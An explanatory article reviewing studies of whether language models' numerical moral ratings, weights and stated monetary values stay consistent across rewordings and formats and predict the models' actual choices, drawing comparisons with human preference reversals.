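# Numerical moral scores from language models: are they consistent, and do they predict choices?

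## What is a numerical moral score, and when would it be decorative?

A numerical moral score is a number that represents a moral judgment, such as how wrong an act is, how much honesty matters compared with kindness, or how many lives must be at stake for a lie to be right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily produce these scores when asked. Researchers also compute their own from the choices models make.

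People have begun to rely on numbers like these. Some software agents ask a language model what a person wants, fit a scale to its numerical answers and act on the result. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines this design for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, which are not moral goods. But organisations also use models as decision aids in hiring, medicine and criminal justice, where one moral value often has to give way to another, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone who acts on a model's number in such a case is treating it as a measurement. Whether that is justified depends on whether the number stays about the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and whether it predicts what the model later chooses.

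### Stated numbers and fitted numbers

A model can write several kinds of number. A rating places a single act on a scale, such as 8 out of 10 for honesty. An importance weight is how much one value counts against the others in a decision. An option's score is a total that combines ratings and weights. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that equals a unit of another. Any of these is a stated number when the model itself writes it.

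Researchers infer a fitted utility from a model's choices. They show the model many pairs of options, record which option it picks each time, and search for the set of numbers, one per option, that best reproduces the picks. The model never writes these numbers. Weights and exchange rates can come from fitting too, and the method is older than language models. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war when sparing civilians meant losing more soldiers. No participant stated a weight, but the researchers fitted one to the average answers, which gave civilians 0.61 and soldiers the remaining 0.39. The civilians' weight fell to 0.49 in a version of the story where they had supported the war, and rose to 0.80 in a version where the soldiers had volunteered.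 A weight can therefore change for a good reason, and a change is worrying when no morally relevant fact explains it.

A stated number may just be the kind of figure that usually follows that kind of question, unconnected to the model's choices. A fitted utility is calculated from choices, but a computer can find the best-fitting numbers for any set of choices, even a chaotic one. Fitted utilities should therefore be judged by how closely they fit and whether they predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

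### What a scale licenses

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Such a scale can show that one thing is worse than another, but not how much worse. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also fixes the size of the steps, so differences can be compared. Its zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Only a ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero and supports claims like "twice as much".

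A model that rates one lie 8 for wrongness and another 4 has not necessarily judged the first to be twice as wrong, and the steps on its scale may not even be equal. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 matches the step from 6 to 7. Yet averaging ratings, a routine practice, assumes equal steps. Stevens thought averaging ordinal data was strictly improper, though he conceded that it often led to fruitful results.

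Fitted utilities are usually on an interval scale at best. The common fitting methods use only the differences in utility between options, so adding ten to every utility changes no predicted choice. Researchers can then say that one difference is larger than another. To say that a model values one person's life at ten times another's, they also need quantities with a true zero, such as the number of lives saved.

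### A weighted sum and its tipping point

Suppose a user asks a model whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Option A is to tell it plainly, which the model scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness. Option B is to soften it, which the model scores 4 for honesty and 9 for kindness. The model gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4. Option A then totals 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, and option B totals 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0. The options are tied, and a small change in the weights would put one ahead.

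| Weight on honesty | Weight on kindness | Option A | Option B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Tell it plainly |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Soften it |

If honesty has weight *w* and kindness has weight 1 − *w*, option A leads by 10*w* − 6 points, so a change of 0.1 in *w* moves the lead by one point. A model that gives honesty a weight of 0.7 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday has reversed its advice, although either weight would seem reasonable on its own. The shift looks larger as an exchange rate, because a point of honesty is worth one point of kindness at 0.5 and two and a third at 0.7.

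How much stability is enough depends on how close the options are. If option B had scored only 5 for kindness, option A would have won at all three settings, and the variation wouldn't have mattered. But people call a case a dilemma because the considerations nearly balance, so even a small variation can change which option wins.

A weighted sum makes sense only if the size of the steps between ratings is meaningful, as well as their order. If the ratings are only ordinal, A's honesty could just as well be rated 6 as 8, because the four ratings would stay in the same order. But with the weights 0.7 and 0.3, which favoured option A before, that change lowers A's total to 5.1, below option B's 5.5.

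### Five tests

Five tests help show whether a model's moral scores deserve weight: whether the scores are repeatable, whether they fit a single ordering, whether they agree across different methods of eliciting them (procedure invariance), whether they predict the model's choices, and whether they causally affect those choices.

A score is repeatable if the model gives the same number whenever it is asked the same question in the same words. Repeatability is worth having, but it proves little. A model that rated every act 7 would be perfectly repeatable. So would a model that always chose honesty over kindness, kindness over loyalty, and loyalty over honesty, even though no ranking can describe those choices.

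To fit a single ordering, choices must avoid such circles. They must be transitive, meaning that if A is chosen over B and B over C, then A is chosen over C. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with three military targets of equal value. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would wreck an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If a model judges the first attack worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no set of numbers can represent its ranking by wrongness. Statistical versions of the test allow for some noise. Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as a minimum requirement for crediting a model with weighing values, but they add that a process with no moral content could also produce an ordering. A model that always picked the shorter description would also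 be transitive. The test is informative only for choices and direct comparisons, because separate ratings always pass it, since any list of numbers has an order.

An ordering also doesn't specify how much better one option is than another. A model could state that A is better than B by $10, B is better than C by $10, and A is better than C by $5. The ranking is consistent, but the first two amounts imply that A is better than C by $20. Ford and colleagues distinguish a coherent order from coherent magnitudes, and a stated exchange rate needs coherent magnitudes.

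Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) compare it with finding the heavier of two objects, where a pan balance and any other sound method of weighing should give the same answer. A model might produce one coherent ranking when it rates acts and a different coherent ranking when it chooses between them, in which case it would pass the test of ordering both times but fail procedure invariance.

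To test whether a score predicts choices, we have to use it on cases that played no part in producing it. Agreement among questionnaires isn't enough, because a model could put honesty above kindness in ratings, weights and forced choices and still soften the truth in most of the letters it drafts. A score can also predict choices without being procedure-invariant. A fitted utility can predict further answers in its own format while conflicting with answers in another, and Ford and colleagues warn that a system may perform well downstream even if the judgments behind it disagree from prompt to prompt. Even a correct prediction can be weak evidence for the exact score. In the example of the painful truth, every weight above 0.6 predicts option A, so we can't tell from the model's choice of A whether its weight is 0.65 or 0.95.

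The last test is whether the score helps to cause the choice. A score can predict a choice without causing it, since a model might settle on an option first and then write scores to match. To find out, researchers change the written score and see whether the choice changes too. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use "decorative" for steps in a model's written reasoning that look useful but have little causal influence on its answer. A moral score is decorative when it accompanies a choice but neither predicts it nor helps to cause it.

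Under that definition, a number can be flawed without being decorative. A score that predicts choices without causing them is still useful as a measurement. A score that causes choices but changes from day to day isn't decorative either, and it may do more harm than a decorative one because the model's advice changes with it. A fitted utility needs a different causal test, since the model hasn't written a number that researchers could alter. They have to test instead whether anything inside the model plays the role that their number describes.

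### People fail some of these tests too

Psychologists found failures of procedure invariance in people decades before anyone could test a language model for them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal expected value. One pair had a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

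Carelessness cannot explain this, because careless errors would run in both directions, and 144 of the students never made the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a person naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downward too little, while a choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found reversals again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

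Tversky, Sattath and Slovic studied another pair of procedures, choice and matching. In matching, a person fills in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive, for example the chance of winning $750 that would be as good as a one-in-ten chance of winning $2,500. According to the summary in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025), they explained the conflict between the two procedures by proposing that the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. If so, the procedure helps to set the importance weight, and a person may have no "true" weight independent of how they are asked.

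Moral judgments show the same pattern. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save others. The participants compared a gruesome direct killing that saved 100 people with an indirect killing that saved five. A poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), presents the results. People who chose the more right act favoured the direct killing in 60% of pairs, while people who filled in the number of lives that would make the acts equally right implied the same preference in 92%. The group's ranking was the same under both methods, but about a third of the individual judgments differed. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the gap was just as wide, at 53% when choosing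 and 86% when filling in numbers, so it does not come from comparing different people.

In Lemli and Landy's experiment on funding for cancer treatments, participants favoured the more effective but more painful programme in 85% of pairs when matching, which meant filling in a number, and in 60% when choosing or rating. With consumer products, a gap between pricing and choosing can be consistent, since someone may sensibly think one product worth more money and still prefer to own another. Lemli and Landy argue that this defence is hard to make in ethics. If the number a person fills in implies that saving more patients justifies their pain, and the same person then chooses the gentler treatment as the more ethical, both answers address the same question.

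Human moral judgments can still be consistent. Guzmán and colleagues gave each participant 21 variations on the war dilemma and checked the answers against a strict axiom of rational choice. Under this axiom, if one answer implies that one outcome is more right than another, no other answer may imply the reverse. Depending on the version of the story, between 71% and 78% of participants never broke the axiom, whereas simulated people who answered at random typically broke it 61 times. But participants always answered by choosing from a menu. People can apparently be consistent within one format and still contradict themselves between formats.

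Many psychologists infer that people construct preferences when asked, instead of retrieving stored ones. Landy and colleagues interpret their results this way, at least for some moral judgments. In the theory that Guzmán and colleagues defend, the mind also constructs a ranking for the situation at hand and then discards it. On either account, the question partly shapes the answer, and there is no obvious reason to expect this to be less true of a language model, which answers by continuing a text.

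Human inconsistency is therefore a fair baseline for some purposes. If most people would make the same reversal as a model, the reversal doesn't show a special defect in the model. But the fact that people are also inconsistent doesn't make the model's score reliable. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded from their own data that attempts to infer people's utilities from bids or choices deserve suspicion. People can also reconsider their answers. In a version of the experiment with real stakes, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 participants about their reversals, and nine changed at least one response, some after very little persuasion.

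Moral scores need to be consistent because of how people use them. Ford and colleagues' tests require answers to differently framed questions to agree because anyone who treats both kinds of answer as estimates of one utility has already assumed that they do. The tests don't assume that humans would answer consistently. Consistency also matters to someone using a score to decide whether to tell a friend the truth. If a change of format turns a weight of 0.7 into 0.5, the advice reverses, whether the weight came from a model or a person.

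## Does a moral rating change when the question is reworded?

The simplest way to get a moral score from a language model is to describe an act and ask the model to rate it. The rating should depend on the act, but it can also depend on morally irrelevant details of the question, such as the direction of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that treats a lie as mildly acceptable should rate it 6 if 10 means "totally acceptable" and 4 if 10 means "totally unacceptable". A model that tends to write high numbers might write 7 and 5 instead, which would make the lie look more acceptable on the first scale than on the second.

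Models can also lean towards the answer listed first or last, towards "yes" or "no", or towards one letter when the options are labelled A and B. Format can affect more than ratings. Adding a neutral answer option can change how much a model appears to value lives, and changing the order of the options can change its rankings.

Sampling noise also changes ratings. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a 6 on one try and a 7 on the next. Averaging many answers removes this noise but not the other effects, because those push every answer to the same question in the same direction.

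### How far reworded scales move a rating

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these effects in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the summer of 2026. Most of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations. The models judged 20 dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for a greater good and keeping the rule. The main results use 18 of these, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer.

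Huang asked the model to rate each option in 12 versions of the question. The scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and high numbers meant approval in half of the versions and disapproval in the other half. Depending on the version, Huang asked whether the option was "acceptable", whether it was "right", or whether someone "should" do it. Each version was given in a fresh conversation, so the model could not match its answer to an earlier one.

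Huang then converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the rating of the rule-keeping option from the rating of the rule-breaking one. The result is the model's stance, which runs from −1 to +1. If a model rates breaking the rule 8 out of 10 and keeping it 3, its stance is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5.

Across the 12 versions, the typical spread in a model's stance on a dilemma was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, with a median of 0.14. A spread of 0.14 equals 1.4 points in the gap between two ratings out of 10. Stances differed much more between dilemmas, covering at least 1.35 of the stance scale's 2 points in every configuration, so rewording will rarely turn strong approval into strong disapproval. But if a model rates two options 6 and 5, another version of the question could easily reverse their order.

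Sampling noise made up only about a tenth of this variation in the median configuration. When Huang repeated a question word for word, the model gave the same rating every time in 40% of cases. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for about 45% of the variation that came from the form of the question, the direction of the scale for 20%, and the interaction of the two for another 25%. The length of the scale hardly mattered. So ten identical answers to one version of a question are weak evidence of how the model would answer another version. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because an act can be acceptable without being what someone should do.

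### What a yes or no adds

Yes-no questions can distort a model's judgment far more than rating scales do. Suppose a model gets the question "Do you approve of this?" and, in a separate conversation, "Do you oppose this?" A model with a settled view that says yes to one should say no to the other, so its two rates of answering yes should add up to 1. Yes-no bias is the departure from that:

bias = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

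A model that always says yes scores +1, and a model that always says no scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias. It was −0.91 when the questions listed "yes" before "no", which means that the model said no to both questions nearly every time. When "no" was listed first, the bias was −0.49. Half the difference between the two figures (−0.21) measures the model's tendency to choose whichever answer came last. Their average (−0.70) measures its tendency to choose "no" in either position. The estimates are rough, because Huang could decode every answer in only 43% of the planned comparisons for this model.

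A person might say no to both questions out of neutrality. To separate a preference for the word "no" from a tendency to reject, Huang had the models answer with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied the verb, the order and the meaning of the letters. With these balanced, any remaining lean is towards affirming or rejecting, whatever the wording, which Huang calls verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Neutrality is therefore a poor explanation, since a neutral model would also have rejected both questions when answering with letters.

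GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off showed the opposite pattern. Its yes-no bias was only −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, so it leaned towards affirming whichever question it got. The lean persisted when numerals, symbols or other labels replaced the letters. Comparing only yes-no answers would not have revealed this lean. But the size of the effect depends on how the question is reversed. The +0.42 estimate comes from replacing the verb "approve" with "oppose". When Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, the estimates fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

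Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero, and high reasoning effort cut Luna's verdict attachment to +0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

All of these biases matter most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes the probability that a model endorses the rule-breaking option with the formula

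P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance, *m* is the push from the format, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as the stance crosses zero. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, the two forms of the question give probabilities of 73% and 27% at a stance of 0, and 99% and 95% at a stance of 0.8. The same push reverses the verdict when the stance is neutral but barely changes the probability when the stance is strong. A questionnaire full of easy cases can therefore make a model look consistent even when the format biases its answers.

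Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The models committed to one option in 97.5% of cases. In the median configuration, these decisions had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings across dilemmas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is good evidence for the ratings because the decisions were given in a very different format. But the comparison averaged the ratings over all 12 versions of the question, and someone who asks once gets a rating from only one version.

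A stable stance can also be unusual. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning had a stance of +0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. Gemini adjusted its numbers correctly when the scale was reversed, and it chose the same option in free text, so the disagreement seems to be about the dilemma rather than the scale.

### What averaging over reversed scales repairs

One remedy for misleading wording is to ask several versions of a question and average the answers. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* with 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire with nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires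 personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people to help a greater number. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

Marraffini and colleagues put every statement in six versions. Four use numbers, with 7 meaning strong agreement in two of them and strong disagreement in the other two, and the options listed in either order. The remaining two use only words, again in either order. Their evidence that these details matter is thin because it comes from a single statement tested on GPT-3.5. The model's answers differed between versions by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.022).

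Averaging removes some biases completely and others not at all. Suppose a model's real level of agreement is 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the format adds one point to its answer. When the scale is reversed, subtracting the answer from 8 converts it back to the original scale.

| Bias | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Reversed answer, converted back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point towards high numbers | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
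| One point towards agreement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the normal and reversed scales cancels out a tendency to pick high numbers, because that tendency raises agreement on one scale and lowers it on the other. It doesn't cancel out a tendency to agree, because all six versions ask how far the model agrees. The tendency to pick high numbers also doesn't cancel out at the ends of the scale. A model that agrees completely can't write more than 7 on the normal scale, but if it writes 2 instead of 1 on the reversed scale, that counts as 6, and the average is 6.5 instead of 7.

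Agreeing is the more utilitarian answer to all nine statements, so a general tendency to agree would raise the scores for both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. It can't explain why, in the main result, most models endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did but instrumental harm less. GPT-4 scored about the same as people on impartial beneficence (3.64 against 3.65) but lower on instrumental harm (2.04 against 3.31).

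Averaging can also hide contradictions, since a model that alternates between 1 and 7 has the same average as one that always answers 4. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 averages because the answers varied too much, though they set the cutoff by eye. Their measure also combines variation between versions with variation between statements, so a model that accepts collateral damage in war but rejects torture would look less consistent than one that rejects both.

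The averages changed little. Marraffini and colleagues gave nine of the models 90 new statements, which GPT-4 had drafted and three experts had checked, and every average stayed within one point of the original. An average over many statements and versions can therefore be a fair summary of a model's general outlook, but someone trying to resolve one dilemma has to rely on a single rating, which may not be dependable.

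### Changes that ought to matter

Some changes to a question should affect the answer, such as adding that the soldiers in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma had volunteered.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested changes of this kind in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They measured how often models chose to break a moral rule rather than how they rated it, but the same distinction applies to ratings. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. A consequentialist variation adds that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes, an emotional variation adds the hostages' screams and pleas, and a relational variation makes the hostages the decision-maker's own family. They asked each question in three formats and with the options in both orders, then averaged the answers, so the effects of label and position should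 largely cancel out.

With reasoning off, nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Details about consequences had the largest effect on average. GPT-5.1 moved by 5 points for consequences, 4 for emotion and 5 for relationships. Turning its reasoning on changed these figures by less than two points.

People's answers also changed. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the share who chose to break the rule rose by 12 points when the person at risk was close to them. Emotional details raised it by about 10 points and consequences by 8. A change in answers is therefore not a defect in itself, but the models' order of priorities differed from people's. The people surveyed were told to follow their first intuition, which may explain part of the difference.

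Models that answered the original scenarios as people did not necessarily respond to the added details as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people's preferences in only 35% of the original scenarios, but when the added details concerned consequences or emotion, its answers shifted more like people's than most models' answers did. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 scenarios.

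Whether a rating should change with the wording is itself a moral question. Preventing further crimes is a new reason to act, so it should matter to anyone who cares about consequences. The hostages' screams add almost no information, because anyone would expect hostages to be terrified. One statement on the Oxford scale is that people should not favour those close to them. Someone who agrees should ignore whether family is involved, but someone who believes in special duties to family should take it into account. We can't call a model's sensitivity to such a change an error until we decide which view the model should follow.

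Some shifts are hard to defend on any view. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choices of some GPT-4-series and Claude models.

Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant additions, so they can't show how much of the shift comes from the moral content. The consequentialist and emotional versions are at least ten words longer than the originals on average, and the extra words all favour breaking the rule. A model that followed the emphasis of the text would shift in the same direction. The relational versions are less open to this objection because they mostly replace a stranger with a friend or relative and add hardly any text.

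### Does a stable rating measure moral value?

A moral rating could stay the same however the question is worded and still measure something other than morality, such as how pleasant the sentence is. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of value. They started with 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to planning an attack on a crowd. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, keeping the action the same. In a separate set, they kept the grammar the same and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

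The models rated the sentences from −10 to +10 for moral value and for either grammar or the price of the object, and had to return only a score. People also rated the first set of sentences for morality and grammar, and their two ratings had a correlation of only 0.05.

For every chat model, moral ratings had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.99 with people's ratings, and neither bad grammar nor expensive objects affected them much. But the morality of what a sentence described did affect the models' ratings of grammar and price. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave a grammar score of 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

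The table shows correlations for some of the models. A model that distinguished between the kinds of value would have high correlations in the columns for people's grammar ratings and real prices, and near-zero correlations in the two columns for moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar score and people's grammar ratings | Grammar score and people's moral ratings | Price score and real price | Price score and the model's moral ratings |
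|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Gemma 3 4B's price scores had almost nothing to do with price and instead followed the morality of the action that happened to take place near the object. The large commercial models showed almost no conflation of price with morality, so this seems to be a weakness of particular model families and some smaller models rather than of language models in general.

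Cho and colleagues also found evidence that moral content causes the errors. In three open models, they compared the internal activity that virtuous and harmful sentences produce and took the average difference as a "moral" direction. Reversing the activity along that direction while Qwen 2.5 7B rated prices raised the correlation with real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Removing the activity did not work reliably, and Cho and colleagues do not know why.

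The result is mostly reassuring for moral ratings, but it shows that a model doesn't always rate the quantity named in the question. Grammar and price are also easy to tell apart from morality. Legality and politeness, which the study did not cover, are much closer to it and might affect a moral rating more easily.

A model could correlate highly with people's moral ratings just by sorting the actions into good, neutral and bad. Of the 17 actions, seven are plainly good, seven are plainly bad and three are neutral. Scoring these groups +1, −1 and 0 gives a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages for the error-free sentences. The models' high correlations therefore don't show that they can judge how much better one good act is than another, as they would have to when weighing honesty against kindness in a close case.

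## Do the amounts a model states agree with one another?

A model can sort acts into good, neutral and bad without any measure of how far apart they are. Someone who asks it for an amount wants to know that distance. A researcher can check the distance without knowing the right answer by asking for it in two different ways and seeing whether the answers agree.

Stated amounts have cardinal consistency when the difference between two separately stated values equals the difference stated in a direct comparison. Suppose a model is helping a traveller choose between two hotel rooms that each cost $300. In answer to separate questions, it writes that the traveller would pay at most $400 for the first room and $450 for the second. The traveller should then have no preference between the rooms if the second cost $50 more. But when asked directly how much more the second room would have to cost for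 the traveller to have no preference, the model writes $20. The two differences are $30 apart, so the stated amounts are not cardinally consistent.

In this example, the second room comes out ahead whether the rooms are valued separately or compared directly. The two methods lead to different choices only if the second room costs between $20 and $50 more than the first. At $35 more, the second room is the better choice by $15 based on the separate values, but the first is better by $15 based on the direct comparison.

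### An audit with flights, apartments and hotels

Ford and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical audit and ran it in July 2026 on six models: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They switched reasoning off in Qwen and left the other models at their providers' default settings. The audit covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, but no moral goods. The models estimated what a user would pay, given only a sentence or two about the user, such as "Keeping my monthly rent low is my main priority."

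The audit assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price:

U(offer) = U(item) − price

Each item can have any value, so a model could assign higher values to slower flights or smaller apartments and still pass. But the assumption excludes cases where spending changes what money is worth to the user, as it would for someone with a fixed budget.

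The models answered two kinds of question, always in a fresh conversation and with a single dollar figure. An item query names one item and asks for the most the user would pay. An offer-pair query names two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to rise or fall for the user to be indifferent between the two offers. Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and tested the average answers so that random variation would largely cancel out.

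Ford and colleagues ran three tests. The joint test finds the values, one per item, that best fit all the answers at once, and uses the typical remaining error to measure inconsistency. For the two hotel rooms, the best-fitting values are $410 and $440. Each of the three answers is then $10 off, so the error is $10, although a user comparing the two routes would find a $30 gap. Because random variation also leaves some error, the researchers simulated how much to expect from a perfectly consistent model and counted a failure only when the real error was clearly larger.

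The path test, P1, uses only offer-pair queries. It compares the amount stated for going straight from A to C with the sum of the amounts for going from A to B and from B to C. The cross-format test, P2, compares an offer-pair query with two item queries, as in the hotel example.

| Model | Best-fit error, flights | Best-fit error, apartments | Best-fit error, hotels | P1 failures | P2 failures | P2 reversals |
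|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

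The errors are percentages of the listed prices. A reversal means that the two routes favour different offers. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both estimates were clearly different from zero.

Five models failed the joint test for all nine combinations of good and user description. Qwen failed it for only four, but its answers varied more from one try to the next, which makes a systematic disagreement harder to tell from chance. Its errors were not unusually small.

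The high errors for hotels come partly from the design. There were only three hotel rooms, so each fit had to match 23 answers with three adjustable values. A fit for flights had 19 values for 38 answers, so it could match inconsistent answers more closely. But hotels also had the worst results on P2, which involves no fitting. Even at the low end of the margin of error, the gap was at least a quarter of the price in 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, compared with 9 of the 216 comparisons for flights and apartments.

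Yet only one of those 72 hotel comparisons was a reversal, compared with 12 of 108 for flights, where the gaps were much smaller. A likely reason is that the hotel prices were $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so one offer was often better by more than the size of the disagreement, while the flight offers were closer in value.

Across all six models, about 73% of P2 comparisons failed, but fewer than 7% reversed. Switching from one type of question to the other would therefore seldom change which of two offers is rated better, but it would usually change by how much.

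A model's stated amounts can disagree more when a comparison is split into a chain of smaller ones. In an extra test of only four chains, Ford and colleagues split a single change, such as a larger floor area or a shorter flight, into more and more steps. Opus 4.8's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 5.7% of the price with two steps and 17.1% with sixteen. For GPT-OSS 120B, the difference grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. A small bias in every step would have this effect, because the biases add up.

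The audit can't show which answer is closer to what the user wants, and a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about the user. It used one wording for each type of question, so some of the P2 gap may come from the wording. The most important omission is that Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. People also contradict themselves when they price things and then choose between them.

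### Stated and inferred willingness to pay

Ford and colleagues' audit compared two amounts that the models wrote. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) compared stated amounts with amounts inferred from choices, using water quality in American rivers. This is the closest study so far to an audit of moral amounts. Cleaner rivers are not a purely moral good, but they benefit strangers and wildlife as well as the household that pays.

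Alexander and Kling asked six models how a household should vote on a clean-water policy that would cost it a yearly tax for five years, and let them reason before answering. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000 and inferred willingness to pay from the level at which "yes" votes fell below half. In an earlier round, they had asked four of the six models to state the highest tax the household should accept.

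Claude Haiku 4.5 stated maximum taxes of $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. But it voted yes every time on policies for single watersheds, even at $3,000 and for a household with a lower income. GPT-4o mini stated maximums of $400 to $1,200 but voted yes at $3,000 in 87% of cases. Predictions based on the stated maximums would have been wrong for nearly all of these votes at $3,000.

The votes may be less trustworthy than the stated amounts. A model that says yes at every price isn't taking the price into account, and Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so a bias like those Huang measured could explain why the votes didn't change with price. But the stated amounts also varied with how the models answered. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o gave amounts 2.8 and 2.3 times as high when they could reason first as when they answered with only a number.

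Newer models did better in the votes. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time, both at default settings. Alexander and Kling didn't ask either model to state its maximum, so we don't know whether these models would pass the comparison that Haiku failed.

Another check on the amounts is that a whole should be worth at least as much as any part of it. The full study region contained the household's own watershed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning up the region less than cleaning up the watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. Passing doesn't show that an amount is right, though, because their amounts were still about four and six times what people in the original survey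 would pay.

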